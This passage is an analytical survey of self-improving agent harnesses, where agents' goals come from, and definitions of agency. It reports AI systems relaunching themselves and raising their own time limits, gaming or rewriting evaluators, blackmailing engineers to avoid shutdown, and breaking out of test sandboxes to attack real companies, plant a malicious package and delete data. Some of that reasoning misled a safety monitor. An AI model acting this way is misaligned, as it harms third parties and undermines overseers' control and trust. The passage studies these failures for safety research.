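Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the edit in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. The added line used the Python function `os.system`, which normally waits until the command it started has finished. Each copy of the script would then stay in memory while it ran the next, which contained the same line. Because no copy ever finished, one successor each was enough to use up the machine's resources, though it would be too few to make the queries in Veedrac's story multiply.

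The line restarted an experiment, not the language model, so this was not a self-call like those of the recursive language models. The experiments trained small neural networks, so a cap on calls to the language model would probably not have stopped them.

The two papers disagree about the precautions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing". In the later account, the builders recall a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget, and a script that called itself endlessly and crashed. A crash and a clean-up by hand could both have happened, but the descriptions of the sandbox are hard to reconcile. The earlier one is probably the better guide, because the team wrote it soon after the event and it reflects badly on them. (Two of the same researchers worked on both papers, so the second account isn't independent anyway.)

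### Error, by-product or goal

A programming error would explain the relaunch. A program that starts itself needs a condition for stopping, and beginners often leave it out. In another run, the generated code saved a checkpoint of its network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and nobody supposes that the model wanted this result.

The builders saw more in the relaunch, and in the account they gave Dharna and colleagues they list it among "sneaky ways to run code for longer". They also list a different kind of edit. When experiments overran the time limit, the model sometimes raised the limit, in one case from two hours to four, instead of making the code faster. That edit does look like a by-product of pursuing the task. The harness sent each time-out back to the coding assistant as a fault to fix, with up to four further attempts. Raising the limit is one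 way to fix that fault, and a limit that appears in the code looks much like any other setting.

If the system had a goal of its own, such as staying in operation, we would expect to see relaunches in many runs, a second method after somebody blocked the first, or copies that did something useful once they were running. Neither paper reports any of these, and "sneaky" is an inference from the code. The time-limit edits are decent evidence of a model pursuing its task past a boundary, but the relaunch is most likely a mistake, perhaps one made while trying to get an experiment to finish. A person still had to deal with it, because an executor that runs whatever it receives can produce unbounded recursion even if the system has no goal of its own.

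### An improver applied to itself

A year earlier, researchers had built a program that applied itself to itself on purpose, for a set number of rounds. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) called it the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. It starts from a short "seed improver", written by people, which takes three things: a program s, a utility function u that scores programs, and a language model L. The improver asks the model for several better versions of s, scores each with u and returns the best:

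s′ = I(u, s, L)

Given a program that searches for cheap train fares and a function that scores the fares it finds, the improver would return a program that finds cheaper ones. But the improver is a program too, so it can also be the thing that gets improved. For that it needs a score, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average quality of what an improver produces over a set of tasks D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

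Each round then hands the current improver its own source code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The prompts in this step contain the improver's code and a general description of û, but not the tasks. The model therefore can't tailor the improver to a particular task and has to look for better general search methods.

GPT-4 proposed many ways to improve programs. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best versions and tries to extend each. It also proposed improving a program one function at a time, genetic algorithms, and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck. These are textbook methods, but applying them to calls to a language model was fairly new. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before anyone had published the best-known technique that resembles its beam search. Some of its ideas were hopeless, such as genetic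 algorithms that changed characters at random.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits add up to an odd number, some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers produced after four rounds and tested it, unchanged, on five other problems. On random 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its programs scored 75.1%, against 21.2% for the seed improver's. On dividing a network into two parts, the score rose from 58.7% to 74.2%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

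With GPT-3.5, the average score fell instead. Only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%, often because a change that was harmless in a short program broke the improver. Zelikman and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the generated programs tried to bypass their restrictions.

STOP improved the harness but didn't change the model's weights, so the model itself was as good in the last round as in the first. For that reason, Zelikman and colleagues declined to call the method full recursive self-improvement, the old idea of a machine that redesigns all of itself and gets better at doing so.

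### Agents that edit their own harness

Later systems apply the method to whole agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of that name, alludes to a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a coding agent, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. It begins with one simple agent, a frozen model with two tools, and repeats a cycle:

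1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

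After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to produce a gap like that. The rewrites were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose between them. They also helped when the agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

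In that system, people had written the instructions for turning test logs into a proposal, and the agents couldn't edit them. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes this step part of the editable code. The new system did about as well as the original on Polyglot and also worked outside programming. On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, it went from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

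In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE², a system that rewrites a machine-learning research agent. It keeps a rewrite only if the new version beats the best grade so far on data the agent never sees. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. On a separate set of tasks, the rewritten agent also exploited flaws in the scoring less often, in 32% of cases instead of 55%, although nobody had selected for that.

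The most cautious of these designs is probably Ganesan's (2026) *Infinity Machine*, the work of one independent researcher. It separates a "genome" of prompts, tools and notes, which the system may edit, from a "kernel" that holds the scoring, the budgets and the rules for accepting changes. A change must not do noticeably worse on either of two sets of tasks, and it may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. Only one change that the system derived itself reached this test, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, including one against repeating failed searches. It raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but the kernel rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much. The system produced new results in quantum information, but with the harness that Ganesan had given it.

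| System | What could change | What stayed fixed besides the model | What a variant had to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | the improver | tasks, scoring, number of rounds | score best among the versions tried | 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's prompts, tools and workflow | tests, archive rules, choice of parents | run, and still be able to edit code | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench |
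| Hyperagents | the agent and its improvement procedure | tests, choice of parents | pass early tests to earn a full evaluation | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |
| AIDE² | the research agent's code | hidden grading, budget per task, the agent proposing rewrites | beat the best hidden grade so far | 0.703 to 0.778 |
| Infinity Machine | prompts, tools, notes, improvement procedure | scoring, spending limits, acceptance rules | hold its scores at no more than 1.5 times the cost | 0.927 to 0.944, rejected |

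Other groups draw the boundary in much the same place. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent rewrite all the source code that runs it, but keeps fixed both the model and the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. Selection methods vary more. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents.

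### Better agents and better improvers

A system can improve itself seven times without getting better at improving itself. Self-reinforcing growth would require it to get better at this, and the evidence that systems do is mixed.

One piece of evidence in favour is that the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off when the first agent had to make all the changes. Hyperagents had a similar control, which scored 0 on the paper-review task, compared with 71% for the full system. But both systems deliberately started from a very simple agent, so these comparisons show only that an evolved agent makes better changes than a crude one.

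Srikanth and colleagues also ran a harder comparison, which they call the ignition test. In their main run, the commercial agent had proposed every rewrite. For the test, an improved agent proposed the rewrites in three runs of 50 rounds, and the commercial agent did so in another three. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the commercial one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 rounds rather than 40, which suggests it may be faster, but three runs each are too few to confirm it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues likewise say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

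Systems that start with lower scores also tend to gain more. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists before-and-after scores on SWE-bench. SICA, an agent that edits its own code, went from 17% to 53%, which closes 43% of the distance to a perfect score. HarnessFix, which repairs a harness using records of its runs, went from 45.3% to 57.3% and closed 22%. Live-SWE-agent, which writes itself new tools while working, went from 70.6% to 75.4% and closed 16%. The comparison is rough because the models and sets of tasks differ, but the pattern is what we would expect if much of what these systems do is fix a poor harness.

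As with CodeAct, the gain depends on the model. In *HarnessX* (2026), the same improvement loop raised GPT-5.4's score on 55 programming tasks from 45% to a peak of 64% but gave Qwen3.5 no lasting gain.

The gains from simple repetition shrink even faster. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) had agents revise their own bug fixes over four rounds without changing the harness. For a Claude Sonnet model, successive revisions gained 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029, with each later gain about 43% of the one before. If that ratio continued, all further rounds together would add only about 0.022.

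### What stopped them

In Veedrac's paperclip story, the generated scripts multiply, improve and choose which branch survives. The AI Scientist's script started more copies of itself but didn't improve them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could improve by writing their successors' code, but they couldn't multiply on their own because a fixed program decided whether each successor ran and whether it produced successors.

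The deliberate systems ended mainly because someone had chosen the number of rounds in advance. The other main limit was on spending. AIDE² gives every candidate the same budget for each task, covering both model calls and running its code, so none can raise its grade by spending more. Ganesan added a cap on single runs, $4 by default, after one run spent $7.15 in 40 minutes and pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The program checks that cap before every model call.

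Even a time limit may not stop a script that restarts itself through the operating system, if the limit kills only the first process and leaves its descendants running. The direct remedy is to cap the number of processes an account or container may run, which operating systems have allowed for decades. Lu and colleagues recommended containers, restricted internet access and storage limits after their runaway script, but a container limits the number of processes only if somebody sets that limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in sandboxes with strict time and resource limits, and its developers reported no harmful behaviour.

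Fixed evaluators kept bad variants from spreading, but they were easy to get wrong. An early scoring formula in STOP gave one program an accuracy of over 1000% because the program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round. When the task was to build the smallest network that could add ten-digit numbers, an agent reduced the parameter count to one by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. In a later run, an agent wrote the scorer and reversed its scale, so a record-breaking answer would have scored below the old record, and every automatic check missed the error.

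An agent that rewrites itself may be able to affect even a fixed evaluator. One of AIDE²'s scoring scripts failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the improved agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it changed how the evaluation behaved, and the agent might also have been able to make an unhelpful change.

The Infinity Machine leaves one such decision to a person. If a change to the genome raises a score by more than 0.3, the kernel holds it for human review, on the assumption that such a large jump is more likely to be a fault than a discovery. The rule has not yet applied, since the only change to reach the kernel raised the score by 0.017.

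## Where the goal of the assembled system comes from

People wrote nearly all the scores that the self-improving programs were built to raise. Most agents work from a sentence in a prompt, which is less exact. A harness lets the train-booking loop send orders and record refusals, but the preference for a €19 seat over a €25 one has to come from somewhere else. The right safety measure depends on that source. An operator can edit a goal that exists only in the prompt, but if training put the goal in the weights, rewording the prompt may only hide it.

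The goal might come from the traveller's instruction, a character the model imitates, or training that rewarded outcomes. Even an innocent goal can cause harm if the most effective way to reach it is harmful. One system can have all of these at once.

### The instruction

The harness repeats the traveller's request in every prompt, and the model returns an action that would plausibly follow it. If the traveller replaces "cheapest" with "fastest", the system will buy a different ticket, even though the model's weights are the same. An easy way to test whether the goal comes from the request is to change the request and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If the request is the only source, deleting it should leave an agent that pursues no particular goal.

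*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an experiment close to that deletion. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a loop based on ReAct, with a place to store notes and a way to message a human operator, who normally only replied to messages. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, 18 runs in all, and each cycle after the first began with the text that ended the previous one.

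Every agent found something to do. In seven runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One that used OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, wrote a Python test it could not run, and spent its last cycle looking for bugs in the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of them, for example, tried to predict its own next action and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 had one run of each kind.

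The models had the same prompt, so most of the difference between them presumably comes from their weights. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data, not to self-awareness. But the prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was following instructions. The operator's answers also gave the agents ideas. And Szeider set the models' sampling to be nearly repeatable, so three matching runs are weaker evidence than three independent runs would be.

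No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That is mildly reassuring, since asking would have taken only one message. But these agents could only write notes and messages, so this is little evidence of what the same models would do with a bank account.

### Characters

In response to Veedrac's essay, the commenter janus pointed out that a model that predicts text about people with plans has to predict the plans too. Janus calls such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. On this view, the model is roughly like the laws of physics, which produce a fox's chase of a rabbit without favouring either animal. The same weights can continue a scene for the thief or for the detective, so skill at prediction doesn't determine which goals will appear.

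Janus also argued that pretraining does not reward a model for steering the world towards text that is easier to predict, because nothing in pretraining depends on the effects of the model's outputs.

An agent loop can still pick up goals that nobody typed in, from a character the model is imitating. If a prompt happened to read like the diary of a habitual fare dodger, the most likely next action might be to board without a ticket.

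In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to current chatbots. They propose that training after pretraining mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that each training example makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer. This would explain why, in one experiment they discuss, models trained to slip insecure code into answers to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The broader change disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it then showed obedience rather than malice.

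A goal borrowed from fiction would be a good sign of this source. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to explain how it differed from other assistants. The researchers wrote the opening of its private reasoning, a reminder not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". It's hard to imagine a training task that rewarded making paperclips, but they are the standard example in writing about AI takeover. Because the researchers supplied the premise that the model had a secret goal, the test doesn't show that Claude normally has such a goal.

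Researchers can also look inside the network. Anthropic has identified patterns of activity, which it calls persona vectors, that control a model's character traits. If an agent's harmful goal came from an imitated character, the patterns for that character's traits should be active while the agent pursues the goal, and suppressing them should make the agent pursue it less strongly.

The remedy would be to change the character, either through the prompt or through training text with better-behaved AIs in it, which Marks and colleagues recommend. The model could still play a villain, as it must to predict novels. They also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the model's behavior. The model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, in which case a nicer Assistant wouldn't help much.

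### Goals that reward training leaves behind

Reward training strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score, which may not be what the designers intended. Suppose developers train a booking agent on the number of confirmations it collects. It may learn to book good seats, or it may learn to collect confirmations even for the wrong date. Both behaviors score well unless someone checks the dates.

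More worryingly, the model may learn about the scoring itself. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might pursue approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim. LawZero uses "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that training produced but nobody specified. Its remedy is to stop rewarding outputs for their consequences.

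Researchers can detect a goal that comes from training by keeping the prompt and harness the same and changing only the training. Anthropic did this in a simplified copy of an attack in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The task could be solved only by breaking into a package server, planting a malicious dataset on a simulated Hugging Face and using a stolen credential to read private data. None of eight production models, including Claude Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated site. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

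That is strong evidence that reward training can make an agent dangerous even if its instruction and tools stay the same. The variant seems to have learned to do almost anything to complete the task. The test showed no sign of a separate goal that would outlast the task.

### Harmful means to an innocent end

Veedrac argued that the danger comes from skill at finding effective answers, even when the goal is ordinary. Suppose the traveller asks for a seat on a full train and the agent has gained access to the railway's reservation system. The agent could get the seat by cancelling a stranger's booking. It would still be pursuing the traveller's goal, but the traveller would be horrified by the method.

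If this is the source, the harm should appear when the permitted ways of doing the task fail, and stop once the agent has finished or can drop the task. Forbidding harms in the instruction helps only with those that somebody thought of, so limiting the agent's permissions and giving it an acceptable way to fail is more reliable.

People disagree about how often effective means are harmful. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* says the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in the idea that most goals lead to similar dangerous means, but thought the claim that catastrophe is the default was vastly overstated. One of Anthropic's tests partly supports his doubt. It gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross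 it in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, but the later and more capable Mythos 5.1 never did. If skill at finding means were enough to cause the harm, Mythos 5.1 should have been among the worst, so training evidently affects which effective means a model will use.

Some results fit more than one explanation of where the goal came from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments in which models from several developers, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The models may have done so in order to finish their tasks, which they couldn't do once shut down. They may also have been imitating science fiction, in which an AI that fights its own shutdown is a familiar character.

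### The case for goals written in English

Some philosophers think building agents out of language models is good news. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They define a language agent as a language model together with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5. A program recorded what each resident observed, picked out the important memories and had the model write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

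Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents that learn a goal from a numerical reward. Researchers trained one such agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Someone who wants a language agent to win can write "Try to win the race", and the model already has enough common sense to rule out circling in the lagoon. Another reward-trained agent learned to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them as if they were valuable in themselves. A language agent could read that keys are for opening chests and take only as many as it needs.

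They also argue that people can read a language agent's goals and plans. The network that writes a plan is as hard to understand as a brain, but we routinely predict what other people will do from their beliefs and desires, without examining their neurons. A person or a weaker AI could read each plan and block any dangerous one before the agent acted on it.

They then estimate how much this matters. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humans lose control of human-level AI with catastrophic results. It multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

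| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally useful unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
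| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrations, not measurements, and they depend on one another. If what an agent writes does not govern what it does, the first three reductions all shrink and the estimate moves back towards 10%. The estimate also covers only accidental loss of control, a limit Kirk-Giannini stresses in reply to a critic who worried that obedient agents would be useful to criminals.

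Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future model might write a party plan that served its own hidden goals. They answered that the model has no information about the agent it is part of, and that its weights don't change during use, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory file, where people could read it. They also suggested having a second model check each plan, or acting only when ten copies of the model agree.

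### Two objections

A language agent's written desires are inputs to the model, and the weights determine what the model does with them. When the essay appeared on an online forum, a commenter pointed out that a human planner draws on everything stored in the brain as well as on written notes, and asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text could capture. A model's written reasoning can also misstate what led to its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 followed a hint in the prompt and then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. They replied that nobody would put such hints in an agent's prompt and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried it. Their reply is reasonable for planted hints, but a long run of actions can also bias a model.

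The other objection is that developers now use rewards to train the model inside the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treated language agents and reward-trained agents as rivals. They conceded that if language agents performed worse, investment would shift to reinforcement learning, and they suggested confining it to modules for narrow skills. Developers combined the two approaches instead, so the problems with the boat and the keys can return in the component that writes the plans. Their answer about hidden goals is also less convincing now, because prompts routinely tell the model that it is an agent and list its tools.

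### Seven runs on the real internet

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents contains evidence for both sides. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the runs were exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

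- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
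- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it broke into a third party's machine.

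Anthropic first reported three of these cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. The September assessment withdrew that judgement. It found that the models were reckless, continuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. A configuration error can't explain every such case, because in a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

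The bias was large. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each result from its run separately, it judged that 79% came from real systems, but during the run it had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The researchers then edited the transcripts and restarted the models from chosen points.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the systems were real | statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45% |
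| Mythos 5 | a line stating that the host was on the public internet | no uploads by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | a reminder of the permitted scope | 90% stopped at once, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company was real | actions against it went from about 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a banner on the site forbidding access | about 23% |
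| Opus 4.7 | a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal model | permission to end a broken task without penalty | it always quit within four turns of losing its target |

The first row counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, because the behaviour stayed the same when the written belief changed. The reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed. The reminders are a problem for relying on "do not harm humans" in the prompt, since three turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken an explicit rule.

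But the plan itself was readable. More than 1,300 actions before it succeeded in uploading a malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that it would do so, and a person reading along would have had hours to intervene. The written plans were a good guide to what the model was about to do, so oversight by reading can still work if the reader ignores the written justifications, which were a poor guide to whether the model should be allowed to do it.

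### What the incidents support

The goal came from the instruction in all seven runs, since the models kept looking for the flag. Most of the harm came from their search for ways to get it. Three of the four models turned to outside systems after the permitted route had failed. Mythos 5 left its environment much earlier, but it was also looking for a way to get the flag.

Reward training probably explains why the search went so far. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a branch of the same model that had trained on more tasks designed to teach boundaries, such as impossible tasks where only giving up earned a reward. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the branch had a median of 2 and Mythos 5 had 4. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Still,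 Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as reward training went on, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the rewards directly taught the habit.

The edited instructions promised that quitting would carry no penalty, so a model that acted only to maximize its score might also have quit. This makes the internal model's quitting weaker evidence against a deep-seated drive to finish than it seems.

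The explanation based on characters is the least tested. A contestant in a hacking competition would also treat everything in reach as part of the game. Anthropic suggests another origin for that habit, that the models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because much of the training takes place in simulations.

There are reasons to be cautious about the finding on concealment. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is worrying but modest. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

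All of these models, and most or all of Szeider's six, had extensive training as agents, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how bare predictors behave. The ReAct experiments are more relevant, since they show that an instruction can give a goal to a model that was never rewarded for reaching one. It is unknown whether such a model would also break into a stranger's server when the permitted route failed. Researchers could find out by running a pretrained model and its reward-trained successor in the same harness on the same impossible task, ideally with a formal measure of how goal-directed each one is. Neither Szeider nor Anthropic made that comparison.

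## Tests for telling a tool from an agent

To compare how goal-directed two models are, researchers need a definition that works for both, and they have never agreed on one. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the word "agent" "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found much the same confusion. OpenAI, for example, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would include a script that always buys the fare a model picks. By Anthropic's definition, that script is a workflow, not an agent.

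### Who carries out the action

Karnofsky's definition, by which a tool reports and an agent acts, is the easiest to apply. It depends only on where the output goes, so an inspector can tell whether a system is a tool or an agent by reading the harness, without a theory of what happens inside the model.

US federal law has used a similar idea since 2000. The E-SIGN Act, which covers electronic signatures, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records, at least partly "without review or action by an individual at the time of the action". According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), this wording seems broad enough to cover modern AI agents. It also covers the railway's server, which refused the traveller's order for the 7:04 without anyone looking at it. Such a broad definition makes sense for deciding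 whether contracts made by computers are valid, but it doesn't help decide which computers need watching.

A newer, narrower official description comes from the US standards agency NIST, whose *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes these systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". The railway's server doesn't fit this description because it doesn't plan. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, which dates the request to 12 January 2026, contrasts agent systems with systems that only generate outputs.

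Other governments define agents differently or not at all. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the EU's law has no separate category for agents because its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. California's Senate voted 39–0 for a bill that would define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026). In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and reported technical inaccuracies in every definition.

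A weakness of Karnofsky's test is that it counts a coding harness as a tool if it waits for a person's approval, even when that person reviews carelessly. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on who starts the system. People take what he called the intentional stance when they predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, we are justified in calling something an agent when the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. *Decomposing Agency* gives cats and countries as examples of such agents. A country has no single brain, so the test doesn't require an agent to be a single model.

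Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. An observer records everything that goes into a system (x) and everything that comes out (y), then compares two kinds of description. A "device" description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the action that serves it best. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

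P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / (G(y | x) + D(y | x))

Here G is the weighted average of the probabilities that the goal descriptions give to the outputs that occurred, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. One way to set the weights is to give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so that long descriptions count for very little.

Suppose a booking system chooses among three trains on ten mornings and orders the cheapest seat every time. For simplicity, an observer considers only one goal, "get the cheapest seat", and one rule, "order the 7:04". Each allows a 5% chance of a slip, split evenly between the other two trains. If the 7:04 was the cheapest every morning, both descriptions give the record a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the formula returns exactly one half. If another train was cheapest on four of the mornings, the goal's probability stays the same but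 the rule's drops to 0.95⁶ × 0.025⁴, or about 0.0000003, and the formula returns more than 99.999%.

The result also depends on which rules the observer considers. "Return the lowest available fare on the list" predicts those ten choices as well as the goal does and is just as short, so including that rule brings the answer back to one half. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat in the same position, since "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "heat when it is below 20" are about equally simple. A stone is clearly a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It maps a position straight to good moves without search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. So by this test a system can be an agent without memory, planning or a loop,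 and a single call to a language model might qualify.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat the idea as a matter of degree. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does, allowing for any level of competence. In their example, a mouse goes left or right to find cheese. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum with two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

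They also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A model whose forecasts about trains go into a file that nobody opens scores zero for getting anyone to Lyon. The same model connected to a ticket-buying tool may score well above zero. The score therefore depends on the model's setting as well as its weights.

### Whether it would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that Orseau and colleagues considered only what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so a test based on behaviour alone might count it as an agent. The compression test also gives little evidence when a system has only two possible outputs, because any rule for choosing between them is already short.

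Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay put if the pipe were wider. Suppose a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually on the right. Researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, then it was going right to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, experiments like this can identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

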